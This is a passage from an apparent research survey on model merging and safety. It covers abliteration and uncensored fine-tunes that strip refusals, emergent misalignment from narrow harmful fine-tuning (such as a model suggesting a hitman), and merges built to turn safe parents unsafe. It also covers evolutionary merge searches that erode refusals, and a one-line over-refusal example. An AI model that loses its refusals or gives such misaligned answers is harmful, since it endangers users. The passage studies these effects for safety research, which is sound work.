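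Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, rescaled their task vectors to equal length. They predicted each merged model's next-token probabilities by adding both parents' logit changes to the base model's logits, then measured the error as a percentage of the merged model's total movement away from the base. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the error on coding prompts was about 8.5% when they merged coding with safety training and 2.5% when they merged it with mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the two merges had almost the same error.

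Interference depends on the tasks and the prompt even when the vectors have equal lengths. Cosine similarity and other summaries of the weights did not predict which pairs would interfere. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that merge rules designed around the geometry of adapters did little to reduce interference. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) also matched vector lengths in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, and their results still depended on whether both parents had the trait.

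### Directions that remove refusals

The direction of a task vector might determine what a merge inherits if its length does not. Ma and colleagues compared each base model in SkillSafe-Bench with an abliterated version of it. In each layer, they found the few directions that contained most of the difference and called them a safety subspace. A task vector's overlap with the subspace is the fraction of its squared length that lies inside it. Removing just the strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B raised its harmful-response rate from 20% to 64%, while its score on school mathematics fell from 80% to 79%.

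Fine-tunes for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001, roughly what a random change would have. The uncensored parent used in the main experiments had an overlap of 0.99. This gap is less impressive than it seems, because the same developer made that parent and the model that defined the subspace, using the same method. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured other uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

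| Uncensored model | Overlap | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer and method | 0.99 | 61% |
| Josiefied v2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Nerd-uncensored v1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied v1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Nerd-uncensored v1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Orion | 0.001 | 63% |

Orion's makers removed its refusals by further training. It was as harmful as the model in the top row, but had no more overlap than a mathematics fine-tune. High overlap is good evidence that a parent will weaken refusals, but a parent with low overlap can still be unsafe.

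Removing the overlapping part of a task vector before merging reduced harmful responses by different amounts across models, consistent with these figures. With the uncensored parent at a share of 0.6, the harmful-response rate for the model in the top row fell from 46% to 18%, which is about the base model's rate. The rate fell from 62% to 42% for Josiefied v2, and only from 47% to 45% for Orion.

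These models also show that a task vector's length alone predicts little about how it affects a merge's safety. Josiefied v1's task vector was about eight times as long as Orion's, but only Orion's made the merge less safe.

### Is safety separate from other skills?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no set of directions affects safety alone. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They derived their subspaces from ordinary training, using either the full change in weights from the pretrained model to the aligned one or the change from fine-tuning on safe answers.

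One experiment fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest alignment directions. Compared with equally large parts in random directions, this part improved mathematics more after mathematics training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training. These directions seem to make training more effective, whatever its purpose.

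They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing the alignment directions from such updates reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical skill. The harmful updates overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the reverse of alignment training.

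These results mostly do not conflict with SkillSafe-Bench, because the two papers use "safety subspace" to mean different things. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse, follow instructions, and adopt a certain style, so the main directions of the change it makes affect many abilities. Abliteration targets refusal, and nearly all of the change it makes lies in a single direction per layer.

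The papers conflict if Ponkshe and colleagues' claim covers every possible subspace. Ma and colleagues removed one direction per layer and destroyed much of Qwen's refusal while barely affecting its other abilities. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) had found that removing about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models destroyed safety but left the models useful. Refusal, at least, can depend on a small part of a model that other skills hardly use.

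However, harmful training does not have to change that part directly. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes eight successful attempts to restore harmful behaviour, using weight changes perpendicular to one another. Orion is a public example of the same problem. Both sides of the dispute therefore have reason to doubt that a filter based on one subspace can catch every unsafe parent model.

The way a model learns safety may also affect how separable that safety is. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared safety updates with the main directions of a model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when an adapter learned safety and above 0.4 when training changed all the weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes safety and general learning as highly entangled, but rewrites the weights in a form meant to separate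 them during fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a parent model's answers directly is a more sensitive way to screen it before a merge than measuring its overlap.

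## Whether broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning survives merging

Most of the unsafe parents discussed so far had lost some of their ability to refuse. But a refusal test would miss a model that still refuses harmful requests and gives harmful answers to harmless questions. When Zhou and Rodolà merged such models with harmless ones, misalignment fell more than in proportion to the harmless parent's share of the merge. Most of the misalignment remained when they merged two misaligned models.

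### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment that introduced the term "emergent misalignment". The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

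Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly continued to refuse them.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions the team selected. On 48 questions it had preregistered, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

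Turner and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study by training small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. These models, which researchers call model organisms, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then found that models trained on different topics shift their internal activations in a similar direction, and that a direction taken from one model can suppress misalignment in another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes related "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o and reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

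In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust these findings are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused broad misalignment, but about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and further risky training barely brought it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned again. They also failed to find a consistent internal signature of the change. Their results show that superficial features of the training data can distort experiments on emergent misalignment, though they do not deny that it exists.

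### One misaligned parent or two

Zhou and Rodolà used four of Turner and colleagues' adapters, two trained on bad medical advice and two on risky financial advice. One of each was for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the other for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither base model gave misaligned answers on their tests. They combined each adapter with a partner:

ΔW_merge = (1−λ)ΔW_misaligned + λΔW_partner

ΔW is the change that an adapter makes to the base model's weights, and λ is the partner's share. The formula multiplies each adapter's thin matrices together before averaging, so it creates no cross terms. In most experiments, the partner was rescaled so that its change had the same length as the misaligned adapter's in each part of the network. This norm matching stops either adapter from having more influence because its task vector is longer.

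Each merged model answered eight general questions many times, and a judge model scored the answers with the usual cut-off of 30 for alignment. On a sample of 621 answers, a second judge model from another developer agreed with the first at a Cohen's κ of 0.79. One human annotator agreed at 0.80 on 62 answers.

The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained after merging. When the partner is benign, 100% is the misaligned parent's rate. When the partner is also misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of both parents' rates (the proportional baseline).

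| Partner's share | Baseline, benign partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 78 | 77 | 89 | 92 |
| 20% | 80 | 62 | 45 | 91 | 86 |
| 25% | 75 | 51 | 30 | 84 | 86 |
| 30% | 70 | 37 | 19 | 83 | 88 |
| 40% | 60 | 10 | 5 | 96 | 83 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 1 | 95 | 92 |
| 60% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 91 |

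Merging with a benign adapter clearly diluted the misalignment. Giving the benign adapter a quarter share removed about half of the misalignment on Qwen and more than two-thirds on Llama, and an equal share removed almost all of it. If three adapters of similar length were averaged equally and only one was misaligned, the other two would have a combined share of 67%, which is higher than any share in the table. But this applies only when the coefficients add up to 1.

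With a misaligned partner, 83% to 96% of the baseline remained. The trait survived because both parents had it, not because it was dominant, since no merge was more misaligned than its parents' average. Each of these merges was tested on about 480 answers. If the true rate were 30%, chance alone could move a retention figure by about 14 points either way, so the differences within the last two columns mean little. All 14 figures are below 100%, which may reflect a small real loss or an error in the parents' measured rates that lowered every figure together.

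### Why two misaligned parents preserve the trait

*Fuse to Forget* found that averaging keeps what the parent models share, but two parents can behave alike for different reasons. In the linear approximation, the effect survives at full strength only if the medical and financial adapters both raise the logits of the same misaligned answers, though they can use different weights to do so.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that adapters trained on different kinds of bad advice have a common effect, because the base model already contains much of what they exploit. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Adding this difference to the model's activations, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the difference throughout harmful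 fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. The medical, financial and sports adapters all moved the activations in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 on an index where matched random adapters scored 0.11.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible for the misalignment. They trained medical, financial and sports adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one.

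The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the three heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, they recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The overlap may be somewhat exaggerated, because they identified the heads using answers written by the medical model, and the replacement and swapping tests covered only nine questions. Still, the results fit the idea that different harmful adapters strengthen the same existing behaviour, which averaging would preserve.

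### A merge of four harmful adapters

Nadaf also ran the closest thing to a replication of Zhou and Rodolà's merge of two misaligned parents. Nadaf used task arithmetic to merge four adapters, trained separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, bad financial advice and bad sports advice, and compared the merge with a single adapter trained on all four kinds of data together. Nadaf measured the change in log-probability, in nats, of a fixed set of misaligned and aligned answers. The last column below shows the rise for misaligned answers minus the rise for aligned ones.

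| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Net change towards misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on four harmful topics | 128.2 | 44.3 |
| Merge of four harmful adapters | 115.6 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on four harmless topics | 115.2 | 38.0 |

The merge kept nearly all of one typical adapter's effect, which on its own raised the misaligned answers by about 118 nats. Zhou and Rodolà's merges did much the same. Nadaf concludes from the middle column that the merge destroyed most of the combined effect, which is true relative to the sum of the four adapters' separate effects.

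The measure also tracks misalignment poorly. On it, harmless training raised the misaligned answers almost as much as the merge did, and the merge appears more misaligned than joint training in the net column. A judge rated 26.9% of the jointly trained harmful model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless one, but Nadaf gives no such rate for the merge. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Zhou and Rodolà's result.

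### Narrow harm outlasts broad misalignment

A model trained on bad medical advice has two harmful traits: it gives bad answers to medical questions and bad answers to everything else. To compare these traits, Zhou and Rodolà used versions of the eight general questions with scenarios from the adapter's field. For example, the general set includes a user who feels bored, and the financial set includes a user who feels bored while waiting in a bank. The medical set came with the released models, but Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial set themselves, so they consider the medical results better evidence.

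As the benign adapter's share grew, broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm did. On Qwen with the medical adapter, giving the benign adapter a 40% share left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the harmful medical advice. Across 28 such comparisons, covering four adapters at seven shares, the merged model retained significantly more of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment in 22 and significantly less in none. The pattern was the same on Llama when the benign partner was a mathematics or retrieval adapter. Changing the judge's cut-offs for alignment and coherence left between 19 and 22 significant comparisons and still produced no reversals.

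A merge can therefore pass a test for broad misalignment and still give harmful advice in one field. If the unmerged model gave bad answers to 30% of general questions and 70% of medical ones, the merge would give them to 3% and 26%, based on the Qwen retention figures above. Someone who checked 80 general answers would find two or three bad ones and might dismiss them, although about a quarter of the medical answers would be harmful. Testing in the parent's field would catch this, but a person who downloads a model may not know which field that is.

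The gap between how much broad misalignment and how much narrow harm survives varies between models. When Zhou and Rodolà used a random adapter as the partner, Qwen's medical model retained 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm, but its financial model retained 87% and 88%. The paper's table lists the random adapter's share as 25% in its rows but 50% in its caption, and 25% fits the other results better.

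### Is the narrow harm more redundant?

Averaging weakens the whole adapter by the same factor, so Zhou and Rodolà argue that this alone can't explain why one trait fades faster. They propose that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, so it can lose some of its weights and still produce that behaviour. To test this, they removed the partner and set some of the adapter's entries to zero, keeping either the largest entries or the same number chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of each trait that remained.

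| Entries kept | Qwen broad | Qwen narrow | Llama broad | Llama narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 88 | 94 | 87 | 99 |
| Largest 25% | 74 | 86 | 57 | 80 |
| Random 75% | 48 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| Random 50% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Random 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest entries carry most of both the narrow harm and the broad misalignment, so broad misalignment does not depend on many tiny changes that merging would wipe out. In a larger set of 30 random-deletion tests, a larger share of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment survived every time. Zhou and Rodolà take this as a direct measurement of redundancy.

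A simpler explanation is that the softmax can make two traits fade at different rates even when merging shrinks the adapter's effect on their logits by the same factor. Suppose the base model has a logit of −6 for a harmful answer to either kind of question. The adapter raises it by 8 on medical questions and by 5 on general questions, so the harmful answer rates are 88% and 27%. Merging with a partner that has no effect on these logits and takes a 25% share reduces the increases to 6 and 3.75. The harmful answer rates fall to 50% and 9.5%, so the merged model retains 57% of the narrow harm and 35% of the broad misalignment.

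The logits in this example are invented, but harmful fine-tuning seems to have a stronger effect in the field it covers than elsewhere. In Nadaf's fine-tune, 90% of answers in the trained field followed the bad training, and the broad misalignment rate was 28%, although the two measures used different thresholds.

Random deletion may also just weaken the adapter. In the linear approximation, deleting a random quarter of the entries removes about a quarter of the effect on the logits, as does giving a random adapter a 25% share. The two procedures gave similar results. Keeping a random 75% of the entries left 48% of the broad misalignment and 67% of the narrow harm on Qwen, and 36% and 59% on Llama. With the random adapter, the medical models retained 38% and 67% on Qwen, and 36% and 56% on Llama.

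The same reasoning explains why keeping only the largest entries does so little damage. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest quarter contain about 72% of the adapter's squared length, so the adapter keeps much more of its effect.

DARE, which compensates for the entries it deletes, preserved both traits about as well as linear merging did. This suggests that the damage in the pruning test came more from the loss of overall strength than from the loss of particular entries. Redundancy could still play a part. A cleaner test would compare narrow and general questions that draw harmful answers from the unmerged model equally often.

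Broad misalignment can be the easier solution for training to find and still be the first behaviour to disappear when someone weakens the adapter. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller weight changes than becoming misaligned in one field only, and is a more stable outcome of training. This seems to conflict with the fast dilution of broad misalignment, but the studies make different comparisons. Soligo and colleagues compare two ways a model could learn from the same harmful data, while Zhou and Rodolà compare two behaviours of one trained adapter.

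### Which merge rules remove more

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five merge rules with the same benign partner. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment, then of narrow harm, that remained when the partner had a 25% share of the merge. Magnitude pruning keeps only the largest changes, then adds them.

| Merge rule | Qwen, broad / narrow | Llama, broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36 / 57 | 25 / 53 |
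| DARE | 50 / 66 | 38 / 60 |
| Magnitude pruning | 37 / 57 | 20 / 41 |
| TIES | 19 / 44 | 20 / 29 |
| DARE-TIES | 25 / 48 | 15 / 36 |

The table's figures for linear merging are lower than in the main experiment, where 51% of the broad misalignment remained on Qwen and 30% on Llama, so the table is more useful for comparing rules than for exact rates. TIES and DARE-TIES generally removed the most of both traits. Even when the partner's share was only 10%, TIES left 48% of Qwen's broad misalignment, compared with 85% for linear merging. At a 50% share, both traits were almost gone under every rule.

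In other merges, TIES had the opposite effect and carried one parent's behaviour through almost intact, so this result doesn't show that TIES is generally safer. Norm matching may explain the difference. TIES favours the parent with larger changes, but here neither parent had larger changes, and the trimming step still weakened the misaligned adapter. TIES also removed much of what the adapter had learned in its own field, and would have removed a useful skill too.

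### Merging at natural scale

People who merge adapters usually don't match their lengths first, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated the linear merges on Llama without rescaling. With the mathematics adapter as the partner, broad misalignment again faded before the narrow harm at all five shares they tested. With the retrieval adapter, a share of 10% removed both.

The same retrieval adapter had left measurable misalignment when its task vector was scaled to the length of the misaligned adapter's. Nothing else had changed, so its unscaled task vector was probably much longer. Zhou and Rodolà describe the adapter as strongly aligning and conclude that a capable aligned partner can remove misalignment entirely. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one adapter, and a long task vector can overwrite useful skills as easily as harmful ones. A misaligned adapter with the longer task vector might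 have the same advantage, but these experiments did not test this.

### An ability that merging did not recreate

At least one parent of every merge above had emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà also studied an ability that was weak in both parents and strong only in a model trained on the parents' combined data.

The experiment used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent oracle was trained to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the system prompt that produced them. A joint oracle was trained on both tasks. The test was to extract a secret word from a model trained to conceal it, a task none of the three oracles had been trained on.

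On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent found it more than 9.5% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà tried linear merges in many proportions, task arithmetic, TIES and two other combinations fitted to the joint oracle's weights. Accuracy ranged from 6.2% to 12.6%. The best merge therefore had 53% of the joint oracle's accuracy on this task, but it retained 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill, after correction for guessing.

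To explain the failure, they looked for the combination of the two parents that came closest to the joint oracle:

minimise ‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_1 − βΔW_2‖²

The best weighted sum of the parents, with weights α and β, reproduced only 37% of the joint adapter's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Choosing separate weights for each part of the network raised these figures to 40% and 33%. The parents were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.04, so they did not cancel each other out. Most of the joint adapter's change lay in directions that no weighted sum of the parents can produce.

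The missing part mattered for the ability. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the closest combination, accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. When they added it to the base model instead, the model found no secret words. The geometric figures are less conclusive, because two joint training runs with different random seeds might also overlap only partly. Comparing such runs would show how much of the gap is due to joint training itself.

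### Why a merge can still gain harmful traits

Merging safe models may still produce an unsafe one, despite the oracle result. Finding a concealed word is a difficult skill that had to be learned, whereas a harmful answer often needs no new skill. The base model may already be able to give one, and a small shift in the logits may be enough to produce it. As in the snack example, merging can also bring out an answer that neither parent usually gives. Even the best oracle merge scored slightly above both parents.

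Some of the Mistral and WizardLM merges were less safe than any of their parents. People can also cause this on purpose. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful-response rates as high as 85.4% in merges of parents that each seemed safe on their own but were designed to produce an unsafe merge.

### Full fine-tuning, larger models and other harms

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, and so did Nadaf. No one appears to have published a test of merging emergently misaligned models that were fine-tuned by training all of their weights. The results could differ, because training all of a model's weights can change it in different ways than training an adapter does.

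Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning. The model gave broadly misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with the adapter and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The adapter moved the model's activations slightly towards the misaligned direction (cosine similarity 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (−0.10). However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, so models trained that way are suitable parents for a full-weight merge.

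It is harder to predict whether two fully fine-tuned parents would preserve each other's misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the misaligned direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads misalignment more widely through the model in this case. Two such parents might therefore have less in common than two adapters do, even if they misbehave equally often.

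It is also uncertain whether Zhou and Rodolà's results hold for larger models, because their misaligned models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters, and more severe effects in larger models. Turner and colleagues had produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to large models. But if larger models become more severely misaligned, removing the misalignment may require a larger share of the benign model in the merge.

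The harms were also closely related. The bad medical and financial advice were both written in plain English, and adapters trained on them have similar effects inside the model. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models to exploit loopholes in their tasks. Merging one of those models with a bad-advice model would test whether misalignment generally survives merging when both parents have it, or only when they learned it from similar data.

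## Merges chosen by automatic search

People chose the settings for most of the merges described so far, either by hand or by trying every value on a short list. Software can also search for good settings by building many merges, testing each one, and then trying new settings close to the best ones. This search improves whatever the test measures, which is usually capability.

### How the search works

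Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, evolutionary merging, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged a Japanese model with two English maths models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They used the DARE-TIES merge rule with two settings for each parent, a coefficient and a density, which is the fraction of the parent's weight changes that the merge keeps. Six numbers therefore described each merge.

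A standard optimisation algorithm called CMA-ES chose the merge settings. It first drew nine sets at random from bell curves centred on 0.5. The software built the nine merges and scored each one on 1,069 maths problems, counting an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. CMA-ES then moved the bell curves towards the settings that had scored best, adjusted their spread and drew nine more sets. Akiba and colleagues stopped after 1,000 merges, or about 110 rounds, and kept the highest-scoring merge.

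On 250 new problems, the chosen merge scored 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best parent and 35.2% for a DARE-TIES merge with standard settings. The search adjusted only six numbers and trained none of the models' weights. The open-source packages MergeKit and Optuna Hub have since added the method, according to Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024).

### Why a capability score ignores safety

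A search that scores merges only on maths problems ranks two merges equally if they solve the same number, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. Models with nearly equal capability can differ greatly in safety. When Ma and colleagues removed much of Qwen2.5-7B's refusal behaviour, its maths score fell by only a point. On a test of 1,069 problems, a difference that small could be due to chance, so the search might pick either model.

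The search also does not reliably drop a parent that contributes nothing. Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, including a biomedical model and several for other languages. Setting their coefficients to zero would have restored the original merge, but the search did not find that solution, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) found that good merges tend to give almost every model some weight, even models that look bad on their own. An unsafe parent in the pool will therefore probably keep some influence whether or not it helps.

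The search can also produce a merge outside the range between the parents, because the method doesn't require the coefficients to add up to 1. Akiba and colleagues ended up with similar coefficients for all three parents, adding up to nearly 2, so each parent's changes were almost twice as strong as in an equal average. The base model's share was close to −1. In the linear approximation, such a merge moves away from the base model's behaviour, and if the base is the model that refuses, the merge can become less safe than any of its parents.

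Staying inside the range may reduce performance only slightly. When they repeated the search with coefficients that had to add up to 1, the merge scored 50.0% instead of 52.0% on 250 problems, a difference well within chance. However, its average on nine general Japanese tests fell from 70.5 to 65.9. They did not test either version for safety, and caution that their merges inherit the parents' limitations.

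### Searching on domain data alone

Hammoud and colleagues did test searched merges for safety. They ran CMA-ES for 100 steps on the same pairs as in their hand-tuned merges and on a group of three Mistral-based models. Their score differed from the one in the Japanese experiment. Each specialist model wrote and answered questions in its own field, and a merge scored well if it gave those answers a high probability.

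The table shows the percentage of 1,733 harmful requests that each merge answered safely, with the parents' own percentages in brackets.

| Parents | Merge rule | Hand-tuned | Search on domain data | Search on domain and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (91.5, 64.8) | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM (97.9, 48.3) | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
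| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH (91.6, 80.0, 65.0) | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

Searching on domain data alone made seven of the eight merges less safe than hand tuning did. Two of the Mistral and MAmmoTH merges fell slightly below the worse parent in safety, and the three-parent merges fell about 16 points below it. The search did not improve capability either. Under TIES, the searched merge of the Mistral pair scored 52.0% on science questions, compared with 53.7% for the hand-tuned merge. For the Llama pair, the scores on biology questions were 73.2% and 74.1%. Hammoud and colleagues had picked the hand-tuned merges for their domain accuracy, which favours those merges in this comparison.

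A negative share for the aligned chat model could explain why some merges are less safe than their worst parent. Hammoud and colleagues use the chat model as the base and give coefficients only to the specialists, so the chat model gets the remaining share. With two specialists at 0.87 each, that share is −0.74, and the merge moves away from its only well-aligned parent. As a rough check, converting the three parents' safe-answer rates to logits (2.39, 1.39 and 0.62) and weighting them by these shares gives −0.02, or 49% safe answers, about what the TIES search produced. For the Mistral and MAmmoTH pair, a coefficient of 1.08 would be enough to give 61.6%.

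This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not confirm it. Its appendix lists the coefficients for the hand-tuned merges, which go up to 1.0 for each specialist, but gives neither the limits nor the winning values for the evolutionary search. TIES and DARE also alter the task vectors, so the logit calculation is only approximate.

Some support comes from LM-Cocktail, which calculates coefficients instead of searching for them. It gives more weight to models that predict the example answers better, and its coefficients are always positive and add up to 1. With domain data alone, the three-parent LM-Cocktail merge gave safe answers 62.3% of the time, close to the worst parent's 65.0% and well above the 48% to 49% from the search. A true weighted average can therefore lose most of the aligned parent's safety, but this one fell only slightly below the parents' range. SLERP gave merges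 inside the range.

The domain score may have favoured less safe merges, because it rewarded each merge for predicting the specialists' own answers, which pulls the merge towards the specialists and away from the chat model. A score that counts correct answers would not necessarily have this effect, so the results do not transfer directly to searches like the Japanese one.

The choice of questions also affected safety. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated biology questions with questions from existing exams and datasets, the domain-only TIES search gave safe answers 89.7% of the time instead of 79.8%, matching the hand-tuned merge. Accuracy barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.8%, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed that the first merge gave about twice as many unsafe answers.

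### Adding safety to the score

To make the search value safety, Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions and collected every parent's replies. Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals, and for each question the team picked one refusal at random as the target answer. The new score was:

score = S_safety + α · S_domain

Each S is the average log-probability that the merge assigns to the target answers, and α sets the weight of the domain data.

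All eight merges were safer than those from the domain-only search, and each was at least as safe as its hand-tuned version. The best Llama merge came within two points of its aligned parent. For the two-parent merges, accuracy stayed within about half a point of hand tuning. The same data helped LM-Cocktail less, adding 1.5 to 3 points, because its formula weights each parent by how well that parent predicts the examples, without any test of the merged model.

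The Mistral and MAmmoTH merges reached only about 78%, midway between their parents' scores. The search could have reached 91.5% by setting MAmmoTH's coefficient to zero, which returns the Mistral model. The team let any parent, including MAmmoTH, supply the target refusals, which may be part of the reason. The score therefore rewarded a merge for sounding like a mixture of its parents, even on harmful questions.

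Too much weight on the domain data cancelled the safety benefit. Hammoud and colleagues varied this weight, α, when merging the Llama pair with TIES. At 0.3, the value they chose, the merged model gave safe answers 96.0% of the time and scored 73.6% on biology. At 1.0, safe answers fell to 88.9%, slightly below the result from hand tuning, and biology accuracy was no better at 73.4%. At zero, where only the safety data counted, accuracy was still competitive.

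Making these merges safer took little accuracy away because the settings hardly affected accuracy. Across all the Llama merges made with TIES, biology accuracy ranged only from about 72% to 74%, while safe answers ranged from 80% to 97%. Accuracy varied far more among the Japanese maths merges, where a TIES merge with standard settings scored 4.4% and the searched DARE-TIES merge scored 52.0%. A search that also had to preserve refusals might have to give up much more capability there.

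Longer searches gave no clear improvement. The share of safe answers rose from 95.7% after 50 steps to 97.3% after 200, then fell to 96.3% after 300, while accuracy varied between 72.2% and 73.6%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that more steps favour alignment over accuracy, but the differences are about as large as chance would produce. The number of training questions had an equally irregular effect. The share of safe answers was 95.6% with 200 questions of each kind, 93.0% with 500 and 96.0% with 1,000. Without repeated runs, a gap of two or three points between searched merges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

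### What a safety score can miss

This approach needs at least one parent that already refuses well, as Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure discards any question that no parent refuses, so the search gets no information about the requests where the merge most needs to improve. Llama Guard 2 both selected the target refusals and graded the finished merges, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect the score and the test in the same way.

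A search that scores models on refusals can select one that refuses too much. Hammoud and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, and their domain tests used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which are a poor way to detect them. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the refusing parent passed on this tendency to refuse too much.

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, give an example of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. They trained adapters for both qualities on Llama-2-7B, then evolved small networks that mix the adapters differently for each prompt and layer instead of using a single fixed merge. Other models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. Asked how to hack a computer network, the most helpful version gave attack advice. A balanced version refused, explained why and suggested legitimate security resources. It scored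 0.74 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The version chosen purely for safety gave a one-line refusal, which scored only slightly higher for safety, at 0.79, and much lower for helpfulness, at 0.30.

A search that adjusts only six numbers can't fit a thousand refusals one by one, but it can still pick a merge that scored well by luck. If 1,000 merges all had a true accuracy of 50% and their luck was independent, the best would score about 5 points too high on a test of 1,069 problems and about 16 points too high on a test of 100. Real merges share parents and test problems, so the actual inflation should be smaller. The remedy is to test the winner on questions the search never used. *Harmony Harness* (2026) gives an example from a related kind of search, which evolved the software around an AI agent instead of a model's weights. The version with the best search score got 35.0 on new tasks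 for function and security combined, while the version the search started from got 43.3.

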